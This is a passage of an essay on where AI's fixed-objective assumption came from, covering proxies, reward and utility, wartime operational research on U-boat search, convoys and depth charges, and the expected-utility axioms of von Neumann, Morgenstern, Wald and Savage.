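# Operations research, decision analysis and the origins of the fixed objective in AI

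## The fixed objective in AI and the fields it may have come from

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually begin by writing down a quantity, such as the number of games won or errors made, and then build a system that makes it as large or as small as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this approach the standard model. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) summarizes it as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". A planning program receives a numerical cost for each action and a test for whether it has reached its goal, and it searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a number after each action and learns to make the total as large as possible. In both cases the objective is what Russell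 (2021), in *The history and future of AI*, calls "fixed, known".

AI shares this habit with older disciplines, and Russell lists four of them. Control theorists, who design regulators such as autopilots, minimise cost functions. Operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. This raises the question of whether AI researchers took the fixed objective from these fields or arrived at it some other way. If they took it, did they also take what those fields had learned about how hard it is to choose an objective?

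### The vocabulary of optimisation

In *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, Phil Tinline defines optimising as maximising or minimising a given number. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, divide an optimisation problem into decisions, objectives and constraints. One of their examples is a company planning routes for its delivery vehicles.

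Suppose the baker can reach her customers by two routes. The main road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes 45 minutes, or 90 when there is a queue, which happens one morning in five. The *objective function* is the formula whose value a method maximizes or minimizes. If the baker chooses to minimize average driving time, the bridge is the better route, because it averages 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 90 = 54 minutes.

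A *constraint* is a condition that an option must meet whatever its score. If the local school must have its bread within 75 minutes every morning, the bridge is ruled out and the main road is chosen despite its worse average. Constraints give no reason to prefer one permitted option to another. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a property developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, where the plan that maximises profit tends to include exactly the minimum. They also show that it matters which of two values becomes the objective. A private bus company may maximise profit while guaranteeing some service to poor districts, whereas a public agency may maximise access within a budget. Both care about money and access, but they can end up running very different services.

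A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred options have a higher expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. A baker who dreads a very late delivery might give a 45-minute trip a utility of 1, a 60-minute trip 0.9 and a 90-minute trip 0. The main road then has an expected utility of 0.9 and the bridge 0.8. The main road is again the better choice, this time without any constraint, because the utilities now reflect how much she minds each delay.

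Statisticians speak instead of a *loss function*, which assigns a penalty to each combination of a decision and a true state of the world, such as 90 minutes for taking the bridge when there is a queue. In machine learning, the loss usually measures prediction error. For example, a program that predicts delivery times from distances with a straight line chooses the slope *m* and the intercept *b* that minimise the sum of (*y* − *mx* − *b*)² over past deliveries, where *x* is the distance and *y* the time. The choice to square the errors matters, because one error of ten minutes then counts as much as a hundred errors of one minute. Laufer and colleagues observe that people sometimes choose a loss simply because it is easy to compute.

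Where decisions follow one another, the number received at each step is a *reward*, and the aim is to maximise the total. If the bridge route has legs of 20, 10 and 15 minutes, the rewards are −20, −10 and −15. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual form of the total,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the route scores −45 and at γ = 0.9 it scores −41.15. At γ = 0 only the next leg counts, and a program might choose a short first leg that leads into a traffic jam. Barto's reason for discounting is that it is mathematically the simplest way to handle tasks with no fixed end. So a number that helps to determine which behaviour is best can enter the objective for the convenience of the mathematics.

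Reward and utility differ in long tasks. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of backgammon, where a designer can set the reward at zero for every move until the last and then at some number between −192 and +192. The utility of a mid-game position is far more complicated because it averages over all future dice rolls.

Finally, a *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted. The baker wants customers who come back, but she uses minutes because she can count them. Smaller quantities in a model can be proxies too. For example, a planner who computes fuel use from one fixed miles-per-gallon figure leaves out speed, traffic lights and the grade of fuel.

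### Five parts of the assumption

The fixed-objective assumption is that the objective is a single number, supplied from outside, complete, known to the machine, and unchanging while the machine acts. A system can meet some of these conditions and not others, and there is no reason to expect all five to have come from the same source.

The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes the strong claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three assumptions that the field has mostly left implicit. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to affirm or refute it. The need for such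 conditions implies that some conceivable goals fail them. A single objective is also hard to use in practice when several people have a stake. Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, remarks that once people cannot agree on a cost function, it is unclear what they gain from optimisation methods (quoted by Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*).

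The objective also comes from outside the machine. Someone decides what to maximise before the method is applied, and the method does not specify who that should be. Laufer and colleagues imagine a board of directors deciding what to do with a year's earnings. The board may prioritise dividends if it has no union representative, but put more into pay if it has one. Either board could give its objective to the same software and get an "optimal" answer.

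Completeness means that the formula leaves out nothing important. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, because the formula does not include working conditions. Pursuing a single value is not enough either, even if it is the right one. Laufer and colleagues note that if a car maker really put safety above everything, its cars would never leave the parking space.

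Russell points out that designers can average away uncertainty about the objective only when no further evidence about it can arrive. Suppose a routing program assigns even odds to the baker wanting speed or quiet streets. The fast route is worth 10 points if she wants speed and 2 if she wants quiet; the quiet route is worth 4 and 9. If the program can never find out more, it can average the two cases, score the routes 6 and 6.5, and choose the quiet one, just as it would if that average were its known objective. But if it can ask her first, it will get 10 or 9, an average of 9.5, which is three points more than if it could not ask. Russell's proposed replacement for the standard model, in which machines learn the objective from human choices, depends on such evidence arriving. He adds that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that their systems would be uncertain about the state of the world,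 but continued to assume perfect knowledge of the objective.

The last condition is stability, but people's preferences change with experience. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. A system that acts over a long period may also alter the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. According to Kun's (2026) review of Recht's book, Recht also wants the objective to be stable over time, as well as unambiguous and measurable, before anyone applies a mathematical method to a problem.

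### The fields in question

*Operations research* (OR) uses mathematics and data to recommend decisions to organisations. It began in the Second World War, when British scientists studied how to use radar installations more effectively, and later spread to civilian management. *Management science* is its business branch. In the United States the two had separate professional societies, founded in 1952 and 1953. *Decision analysis* helps a particular decision maker choose by questioning them to obtain numerical probabilities and utilities. *Mathematical economics* studies choice and exchange through formal models, in which consumers typically maximise utility and firms maximise profit. These fields overlapped. For example, both mathematicians and economists, in the United States and the Soviet Union, worked on linear programming problems around the time of the war. Linear programming is a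 method for finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints. The "programming" in its name refers to logistical planning, not writing code.

The fixed objective has other plausible sources, the oldest of which is philosophy. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given, so the objective already comes from outside the deliberation. Russell traces the later history through the theologian Antoine Arnauld, who in 1662 proposed maximising the expected value of the outcome, and the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with utility. That history ends with the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. On this account, much of the assumption existed before anyone practised OR, and the twentieth-century fields gave it a precise form.

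Logic was the source of a different kind of goal in AI. A logical planner works towards a statement that is either true or false, such as "the parcel is in Leeds". Someone else supplies the statement, the planner treats it as complete, and it stays the same throughout. Four of the five parts are therefore present, but there is no single number to maximise. A fixed goal in an early AI program is thus only weak evidence of influence from OR, and a number to maximise is stronger evidence.

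Psychology contributed experiments on reward and punishment in animals, and later the idea of modelling thought as information processing, in which a goal is part of what the theory has to explain. Cybernetics, the study of feedback in animals and machines, comes closest to the optimising fields. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues described purposeful behaviour as the work of a mechanism that reduces "error", the gap between the present state and the goal state. That gap can be a number to minimise, and here it comes from neither economics nor OR. In 1960 Wiener gave an early warning, which Russell quotes, that people who cannot effectively interfere with a machine at work should make certain that they have given it the purpose they actually want.

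### What counts as evidence of influence

Resemblance alone is weak evidence that one field took its ideas from another. In the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, Russell and Norvig remark that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon implemented Aristotle's method of reasoning from ends to means some 2,300 years later, in their program GPS. The methods are alike, but this does not show that Newell and Simon got theirs from Aristotle. Claims of kinship made after the fact call for the same caution. *Artificial Intelligence and the Management Science Practitioner*, a 1988 article in a management science journal, set out to illustrate the "common bonds" between AI, economics, psychology and OR, on the ground that AI researchers had not stated the theoretical basis of their work. There would have been less need to point out these bonds if AI researchers had openly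 built on OR from the start.

Shared mathematics is better evidence if the fields share a specific theorem, algorithm or model, and not just an interest in maximising. Even then it may not identify the source. *Markov decision processes*, models of sequential choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, are central to reinforcement learning. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes the version in which the agent cannot fully observe the state as a special case of a decision problem that economists already study. But Klein, in a working paper on modelling strategies, finds that closely related models transformed control engineering in the 1960s and macroeconomics in the 1970s. An AI researcher could therefore have learned the mathematics from any of several fields.

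People and institutions that AI shared with other fields help to narrow down where the fixed objective came from. The obvious example is Simon, a pioneer of AI who won the Nobel prize in economics and who, with Newell, published a forecast for machine intelligence in the journal *Operations Research* in 1958. Such contact shows that ideas could pass between the fields, but not which ones did. Simon's prize recognised work on *satisficing*, his term for accepting the first option that is good enough, so he could have carried an objection to maximising as easily as the practice itself. Von Neumann is hard to assign to one field, because he wrote a founding work of mathematical economics and also helped Wiener to organise the early conferences on cybernetics.

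Explicit citation is the strongest test of inheritance, especially when the people who built a method made the citation at the time. Russell states that the algorithmic study of sequential decisions under uncertainty "began in economics and operations research", and cites papers from the early 1950s by Lloyd Shapley and Richard Bellman. That is good evidence for one branch of AI, although Russell was writing seventy years later. Russell and Norvig also credit economics and OR with much of the modern notion of a rational agent. But anyone arguing for inheritance has to explain why, as they also write, AI research developed for many years "along entirely separate paths", and why AI's founders were partly trying to escape the limits of control theory's mathematics.

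*The Irrational Decision* (Recht, 2026) makes the most recent case that AI and these fields share a common origin. It traces a history from the mathematicians of the 1940s, through optimisation, game theory and statistics, to present-day computing. One anecdote in the book suggests that the resemblance is visible from inside AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, once mocked Recht's own work in machine learning as a revival of 1930s optimisation, according to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*. Kun liked the historical chapters but objected that the book offers no direct evidence connecting the early enthusiasts for computing with the behavioural economists, medical boards and businesspeople whom Recht criticises. This objection concerns the link to public policy rather than the link to machine learning, but both links need direct evidence.

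Evidence that AI researchers adopted a technique from another field would not show that they also learned from the experience of the people who had used it. Russell suggests that there was little experience to learn from. In his view, economics, statistics, control theory and OR do not "have much to say about how to identify the purposes we really desire", and assume that someone has simply implanted the objective. This claim can be checked against the historical record, and his own essay gives some reason to doubt it. He describes inferring a person's reward function from behaviour as the sequential form of preference elicitation, and decision analysts elicit preferences professionally.

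## 1939 to 1945: choosing what to measure in wartime operations research

In September 1939, researchers from Britain's radar station at Bawdsey formed a section at the headquarters of Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended the country against bombers. Radar could already detect approaching aircraft, and the section helped the RAF make better use of the warnings. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), Coastal Command, whose aircraft protected shipping, formed its own research section in June 1941, and Bomber Command followed in September.

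Patrick Blackett, a physicist who later won a Nobel prize, led the Coastal Command section. He wanted scientists inside headquarters because the records they needed, such as combat reports and track charts, were too secret to leave the operations rooms. In *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941), he told senior naval staff that scientists could encourage numerical thinking and so help "to avoid running the war by gusts of emotion". He became the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research in December 1941. The US Navy set up a similar group in 1942 to study German submarines, or U-boats.

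Two members of the American group, the physicist Philip Morse and the chemist George Kimball, later drew on its work and that of its British counterparts to write a textbook, *Methods of Operations Research* (1951). They use the term *measure of effectiveness* for the number by which analysts judge an operation or a piece of equipment, and they call the choice of this number the "all-important decision" in many analyses. They add that the choice can be hard. For example, the aim of a traffic system could be to have fewer accidents, to carry more traffic, or to achieve the best ratio of the two. In such cases, they write, the executive in charge must help to decide.

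One case in their chapter on these measures concerns aircraft searching for U-boats. The obvious measure is the number of sightings, but that number rises whenever more aircraft fly or more U-boats put to sea. Morse and Kimball therefore use the "operational sweep rate",

Q = CA / (NT)

where C is the number of sightings, A the area searched, N the estimated number of U-boats in it and T the hours flown. Q is the area that one aircraft effectively searches in an hour. It has a theoretical value to set beside it, which is twice the range of detection multiplied by the aircraft's speed. A patrol plane flying at 150 knots, whose crew could see a surfaced U-boat 10 miles away, should have searched 2 × 10 × 150 = 3,000 square miles an hour. In two of the regions studied the actual figure was about a tenth of that. Morse and Kimball put part of the gap down to U-boats staying submerged and part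 to poorly trained lookouts.

In a third region the rate was lower still because three-quarters of the flying took place close to shore, where an hour in the air produced only a tenth as many sightings as an hour far out to sea. Planning officers had seen only that most sightings came from inshore, which might have persuaded them to send even more aircraft there. Once they had the figures per hour, they moved some of the flying farther out, but kept the rest near the coast because the patrols had other uses that favoured staying there.

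### Guns, nets and depth charges

Early in the war, German aircraft badly damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put anti-aircraft guns on some of the ships, but guns and trained crews were scarce, and the gunners shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. Officials argued for nearly a year about whether the guns were worth having. Analysts then pointed out that the guns were there to protect the ships, and that gunfire might do this by making a pilot aim badly, even if he flew home unharmed.

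The analysts therefore compared losses among ships that fired with losses among ships that did not. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), an article on a naval history blog, reports that in level bombing, attackers sank 25 per cent of the ships that held their fire and 10 per cent of those that used their guns. The figures for dive-bombing were similar. This was not a controlled experiment. Some crews may have held their fire because the attack surprised them, and a surprised ship is easier to hit anyway. Still, Morse and Kimball judged that guns which more than halved the chance of sinking had more than justified their expense, and the ships kept them.

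Anti-torpedo nets, by contrast, looked good until someone counted their cost. The nets hung from booms along a ship's sides and stopped about 85 per cent of the Germans' electric torpedoes and 20 per cent of the air-propelled kind. U-boats carried the two in a ratio of about 60 to 40, so a net stopped about 59 per cent of the torpedoes that struck it (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20). The nets covered only three-quarters of the ship, which reduced the overall protection to 44 per cent.

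The Allies fitted torpedo nets to about 590 ships, and U-boats torpedoed 25 of them. Ten of the 25 had their nets out. Without nets, the analysts would have expected seven or eight of those ten to sink and the rest to suffer damage. They calculated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three and a half ships with their cargoes. Fitting all 590 ships had cost about twice the value of what was saved, before counting maintenance or the fuel and time lost because nets slowed ships down. The analysts recommended against fitting nets to any more ships.

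Another 12 of the torpedoed ships had nets but were not using them. If they had used them with the same rate of success, the total saving would have been nearly eight ships, slightly more than the initial outlay. The verdict on the nets therefore depended on how often crews used them as well as how well the nets stopped torpedoes.

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, which explode under water at a preset depth. Naval Gazing explains an early setting of 100 feet. By the time an aircraft attacked, the average U-boat had been out of sight for about 50 seconds, and it dived at two feet per second, so it would be about 100 feet down. But after 50 seconds under water a U-boat had also turned, and the pilot no longer knew where it was. Morse and Kimball report that in 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still on the surface, and in another 10 per cent part of it was visible. Pilots could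 aim accurately at these boats, but the charges exploded too far below them to do serious harm.

The analysts proposed setting depth charges to explode at the depth that would sink the most U-boats, which meant choosing a depth for the boats that pilots had a real chance of hitting. They recommended 25 feet and told pilots not to attack a U-boat that had been submerged for more than half a minute.

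Sources disagree about how much the shallower setting achieved. Morse and Kimball, who start from a setting of 50 feet, report that the analysts expected the success rate to triple and that it more than doubled within a few months. Naval Gazing starts from 100 feet and reports a sevenfold rise from 1 per cent. The Air Ministry's history casts doubt on a quick, simple change, because no fuze worked at 25 feet until July 1942. A stronger explosive had arrived that April. According to the historian Walton, the share of attacks on visible U-boats that were lethal rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944, but weapons and aiming improved throughout those years. The shallower setting was almost certainly right, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it produced.

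### The size of convoys

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys with naval escorts, and the Admiralty had to decide how large a convoy should be. Large convoys were slower and crowded the ports, but Blackett's team at the Admiralty saw that they were safer when judged by the percentage of ships lost, which was the measure that mattered. U-boats sank about as many ships in each attack on a large convoy as on a small one. If an attack sank about five ships whatever the size of the convoy, each ship was safer in a large one. The same figures had seemed to show that large convoys offered no extra protection, because the number of ships lost per attack was about the same.

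*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy report on antisubmarine warfare, shows that groups of U-boats in the North Atlantic in 1941 and 1942 sank about as many ships per attack on large convoys as on small ones. The average was 4.8 ships for convoys of 15 to 24 and 4.9 for convoys of 45 to 54, or roughly a quarter of the ships in the smaller convoys and a tenth of those in the larger ones.

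This would have been little help if U-boats had found large convoys much more often. They did not, and the chapter explains why with a rough model. If the distance at which a U-boat can detect a convoy grows with the cube root of the number of ships, *n*, then gathering single ships into convoys of *n* multiplies the number of contacts by

*n*^(1/3) / *n* = *n*^(−2/3)

For convoys of 64 ships, this is one-sixteenth. A count of 114 convoys that crossed the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943 supported the argument. These convoys lost about one ship each on average, whether they had 20 ships or 60. At that rate, a group of 120 ships would lose about six crossing in convoys of 20 and about two crossing in convoys of 60. According to the chapter, losses were too few for these figures to be statistically beyond question.

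Merging convoys also concentrated their escorts. Morse and Kimball found that the number of merchant ships lost in an attack was roughly proportional to *u*/*c*, where *u* is the number of U-boats and *c* the number of escorts, and that the number of U-boats lost was proportional to *uc*. The number of U-boats sunk per merchant ship lost was therefore proportional to *c*², so doubling the escorts would quadruple it. The inverse relation between escorts and merchant losses failed when there were very few escorts.

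The authorities enlarged the convoys. Morse and Kimball write that the gain exceeded the prediction, because attacking North Atlantic convoys was no longer worthwhile and the U-boats went elsewhere. Convoy size was one of several reasons they left. The Air Ministry's history attributes their withdrawal in May 1943 mainly to growing air power and, to a lesser extent, to additional naval escorts.

The percentage of ships lost was also an incomplete measure, because the purpose of the ships was to carry cargo. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* supposes that a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port, and that larger convoys would lengthen the stay in port to 20 days. A round trip would then take 30 days instead of 25, and the ship would carry about a sixth less cargo in a year. Larger convoys would have to save enough ships to make up for the lost carrying capacity.

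The chapter applies the same test to convoys along the US coast. Ships sailing alone could deliver the same goods in 69 per cent of the time, but the chapter assumes that 20 per cent of them would be sunk each month at sea, against 4 per cent in convoy. On these assumptions, the independent ships would have carried more cargo in total for the first six or seven months, after which the convoyed ships' total would have been higher. The better policy therefore depended on how much longer the war would last, which nobody knew.

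### Putting different operations on one scale

Some decisions required comparing options that had no obvious common unit. To find the most serious threats to British cruisers, naval analysts counted the months each damaged cruiser spent under repair, and counted a sunk one as 36 months, the time needed to build another. Bombs had caused more than half of the cruiser casualties, but a torpedo hit led to the loss of about three times as many cruiser-months as a bomb hit. The analysts therefore recommended better protection below the waterline, even if that meant less armour above it.

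Coastal Command had several uses for its aircraft in late 1942, and Morse and Kimball compare them by the number of merchant ships each saved.

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Escorting all convoys | about 3 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

Escorting every convoy scored a tenth as much as escorting threatened ones because U-boats threatened convoys only about a tenth of the time. The other figures required more assumptions. For example, 1,100 bombing flights prevented an estimated 15 months of U-boat patrols, and a U-boat sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships.

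Morse and Kimball advise treating two options as equal unless their scores differ by a factor of about three. By that rule, patrolling the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed to reach the Atlantic, was no better than ordinary escort work. The figures could not settle the dispute over the patrols, which critics saw as a diversion from bombing Germany. In March 1943 commanders strengthened the patrols, on condition that neither convoy protection nor the bombing suffered.

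### What made these measures workable

It helped that people largely agreed on the goal. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, lists a handful of possible measures for the campaign, including U-boats sunk, merchant ships saved and cargo delivered. The choice affected tactics, because warships should go out hunting to sink U-boats but stay with the convoy to save merchant ships. But analysts could count all of these, and they served the same end. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, also judged the campaign by the merchant ships sunk. McCue contrasts this with peacetime planning for deterrence, where success would mean "wars averted", which nobody can count. Peacetime analysts at the RAND Corporation would argue at length over which criterion to use.

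Analysts also got results quickly, so they could soon tell when a measure or tactic had stopped working. In the Bay of Biscay, they could follow the sweep rate month by month. It fell to about a fifth of its earlier level in late summer 1942, after the Germans fitted U-boats with receivers that picked up the aircraft's radar. It recovered in 1943, when the British introduced radar on a wavelength those receivers could not detect.

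Analysts could then change the measure, because they worked beside the people who gave the orders. According to the Air Ministry's history, the work of Fighter Command's section "soon fell below standard" when the section moved away from headquarters for a time in 1943. The scientists only advised, and commanders took account of whatever the numbers left out. Morse and Kimball recommend, for instance, that a study of bombing should count physical damage and state that it omits the effect on morale. Wartime practice therefore matched some of the five parts of the fixed-objective assumption, since analysts usually had a single number and its purpose came from outside the analysis. But they did not assume that the number was complete, and they were willing to replace it mid-study.

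Wartime analysts also used their measures to compare far fewer options than a modern optimisation program does. In one of Morse and Kimball's examples, soldiers queued to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so an analyst suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. This raised the capacity of the line by half, and on most days the queue disappeared. With at least one tub for each task, there were only three ways to divide the four tubs. Most of the wartime studies also compared only a few options, such as ships with and without guns, or a few depths for a charge.

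Some analysts calculated optimal arrangements, such as the best positions for escorts around a convoy. But records of past operations covered only tactics that someone had tried, and Morse and Kimball note that crews rarely strayed far from a method that worked. The data could therefore show whether a small change would help, but seldom whether an entirely different plan would be better. This limited the damage a bad measure could do. Judging merchant ships' guns by the number of aircraft they shot down might have led to the guns being removed, but it could not have led anyone to a plan that no officer had considered.

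## 1944 to 1955: the axioms that turned preferences into a number to maximise

Wartime analysts chose a number and then checked whether it served the commander's purpose. Mathematicians and economists took up the more basic question of when a person's preferences can be expressed as a number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern faced this question in their 1944 book on the theory of games, because a poker player who bluffs at random faces a set of chances instead of a definite result, and they needed a way to value those chances. They assumed that players maximise expected utility, and in an appendix to the 1947 edition they proved that this follows from a few axioms about preference.

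Bernoulli had proposed the same rule in 1738, but the statistician Leonard Savage points out in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) that Bernoulli simply postulated it. Critics could ask why a person should care only about the average utility of a gamble and not also about its spread, and the axioms supplied an answer.

### The axioms and the theorem

*The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) sets out a simpler version of the axioms from 1952. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be lotteries that assign probabilities to the same set of outcomes. Write *p* ≽ *q* if a person likes *p* at least as much as *q*, *p* ≻ *q* if she strictly prefers *p*, and *p* ∼ *q* if she is indifferent. The mixture α*p* + (1 − α)*r* gives her *p* with probability α and *r* otherwise.

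| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries | *p* ≽ *q* or *q* ≽ *p* |
| Transitivity | Her preferences do not run in a circle | If *p* ≽ *q* and *q* ≽ *r*, then *p* ≽ *r* |
| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles the choice | If *p* ≻ *q* ≻ *r*, then α*p* + (1 − α)*r* ≻ *q* ≻ β*p* + (1 − β)*r* for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 |
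| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which she prefers | *p* ≽ *q* exactly when α*p* + (1 − α)*r* ≽ α*q* + (1 − α)*r*, for every α strictly between 0 and 1 |

Continuity may seem doubtful when death is one of the outcomes. Savage replies that anyone who would cross the street to greet a friend accepts a small risk of death, and so does not treat death as infinitely bad. Independence became the most disputed axiom. The 1947 appendix did not state it, and according to Mongin it emerged gradually in the work of later writers.

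To see how the axioms produce a number, suppose the trip made by the baker from the earlier examples can take 45, 60, 75 or 90 minutes. We assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome, 45 minutes, and 0 to the worst, 90 minutes. To find the utility of 60 minutes, we ask her to choose between a certain 60-minute trip and a gamble that takes 45 minutes with probability π and 90 minutes otherwise. At π = 0.99 she takes the gamble, and at π = 0.5 she prefers the certain trip. If she is indifferent at π = 0.9, then 60 minutes has a utility of 0.9. If she is indifferent between a certain 75-minute trip and the same gamble at π = 0.5, then 75 minutes has a utility of 0.5.

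The proof follows the same route. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome *b* and a worst outcome *w* in any finite set. If she prefers *b* to *w*, independence implies that she always wants a higher chance of *b* when the only alternative is *w*. Continuity then guarantees that each outcome *x* has exactly one probability *u*(*x*) at which

*x* ∼ *u*(*x*)*b* + (1 − *u*(*x*))*w*

Now take a lottery that gives outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. By independence, she does not mind if someone replaces each outcome with the gamble she finds equally good. After all the replacements only *b* and *w* remain, and the overall chance of *b* is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ). That sum is the expected utility of the lottery. Since she wants the highest chance of *b*,

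*p* ≽ *q* exactly when Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *q*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ)

The argument also assumes that she treats a gamble whose prizes are other gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Mongin counts this as a separate principle, which most early writers built into their mathematics without comment.

Suppose roadworks close the main road. The bridge still has an expected utility of 0.8. A country lane takes 60 minutes on four mornings in five and 75 on the fifth, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. She should take the lane, even though it averages 63 minutes and the bridge averages 54.

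Her utilities are unique except for their scale and zero point. If *u* fits her preferences, so does *v* = *au* + *c* for any positive *a* and any *c*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Multiplying her utilities by 100 and subtracting 20 changes none of her choices, but squaring them would make her choose the bridge over the lane. The squares are 1, 0.81, 0.25 and 0, which still rank the four trips correctly, but the lane now scores about 0.70 against 0.8 for the bridge. Economists had long known that any increasing function of a utility predicts choices equally well when the outcomes are certain. Savage writes that some of them wrongly took this as a refutation of von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose utilities also had to predict choices among gambles.

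The theorem does not establish what anyone's utilities are. A second baker, who minds a 60-minute trip more, might give it a utility of 0.6. She would be just as consistent, and she would prefer the bridge to the main road. The axioms don't specify a formula for utility either. Bernoulli had suggested the logarithm of wealth, and Savage knew of no better general rule, but he pointed out that it fails for large sums. He thought it preposterous that a person with a million dollars and logarithmic utility would be indifferent between keeping it and tossing a coin for either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million. The rule implies this because the base-10 logarithm of a million is 6, which is the average of 4 and 8, the logarithms of the two possible outcomes.

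The theorem assumes that people have complete preferences. Savage considered allowing some pairs of options to be incomparable, which would fit the experience of being unable to decide. He guessed that this would lead nowhere, but conceded that only a serious attempt could show whether he was right.

The theorem also gives no reason to hand a utility function to a machine. It starts from choices that a person can already make and derives a number that summarises them, which she never has to consult. A designer who writes an objective for a machine starts with the number and derives the choices from it. The machine could satisfy all four axioms while pursuing something that nobody wants. The theorem therefore supports only one of the five parts of the fixed-objective assumption, the single number, and only for agents who accept the axioms. Reinforcement learning researchers later looked for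 similar axioms to justify reward.

### Wald's losses and Savage's probabilities

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, treated statistics as a matter of choosing actions. In his framework, a statistical procedure is a rule that turns data into a decision, and its *risk* is its expected loss in a given state of the world. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) calls the loss function a "weight function".

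Suppose an inspector tests two fuzes from a large batch before accepting or rejecting it. In a good batch 10 per cent of the fuzes are duds, and in a bad batch 50 per cent. The loss is 1 for rejecting a good batch, 3 for accepting a bad one, and 0 for a correct decision. If the inspector rejects the batch whenever either fuze fails, he will reject a good batch with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and accept a bad one with probability 0.5² = 0.25. The risk, or expected loss, is 0.19 for a good batch and 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for a bad one.

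| Rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every batch | 0 | 3 |
| Reject if both fuzes fail | 0.01 | 2.25 |
| Reject if either fuze fails | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Reject every batch | 1 | 0 |

No rule is best in both states. One of Wald's solutions was to minimise the largest risk, as if nature were an opponent in a game. By that criterion, the best of these four rules is to reject the batch if either fuze fails. If the inspector knows that only 5 per cent of batches are bad, he can average the two risks instead, and the best rule is to reject only if both fail, with an average loss of about 0.12. But if the loss from accepting a bad batch is 20 instead of 3, rejecting when either fails is again best. The inspector cannot learn from the test results whether that loss is 3 or 20. Wald placed the weight function among the assumptions of the problem, so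 the statistician must get it from somewhere else.

Savage discusses a common measure of loss, the square of the error in an estimate. He writes that, on close scrutiny, the true penalty is never even roughly proportional to the square when errors are large. He still accepts the formula where large errors are so unlikely that the simpler mathematics outweighs the inaccuracy. Anyone who uses the formula in a new setting therefore has to check that large errors are rare enough there too.

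Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. That suits a casino, where the chances are known, but not a horse race. Savage wanted to derive probabilities as well as utilities from a person's choices. In his theory, an *act* assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. In one of his examples, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is an act whose consequence is a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer protects the other five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash.

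Savage finds out which of two events a person thinks more probable by offering a bet. Someone with a brown egg and a white egg picks one, and wins a dollar if it is good. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good. Comparing such bets with bets on numbered lottery tickets can turn this ranking into numbers. If he prefers betting on the brown egg to holding 70 of 100 tickets, but prefers 71 tickets to the egg, his probability that the egg is good lies between 0.70 and 0.71.

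The central idea in Savage's seven postulates is the *sure-thing principle*. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and he would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would win. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. From the postulates Savage proved that a consistent person chooses as if maximising

Σ *P*(*s*)*u*(*f*(*s*))

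where *f*(*s*) is the consequence of act *f* in state *s*, and both the probabilities *P* and the utilities *u* are the person's own.

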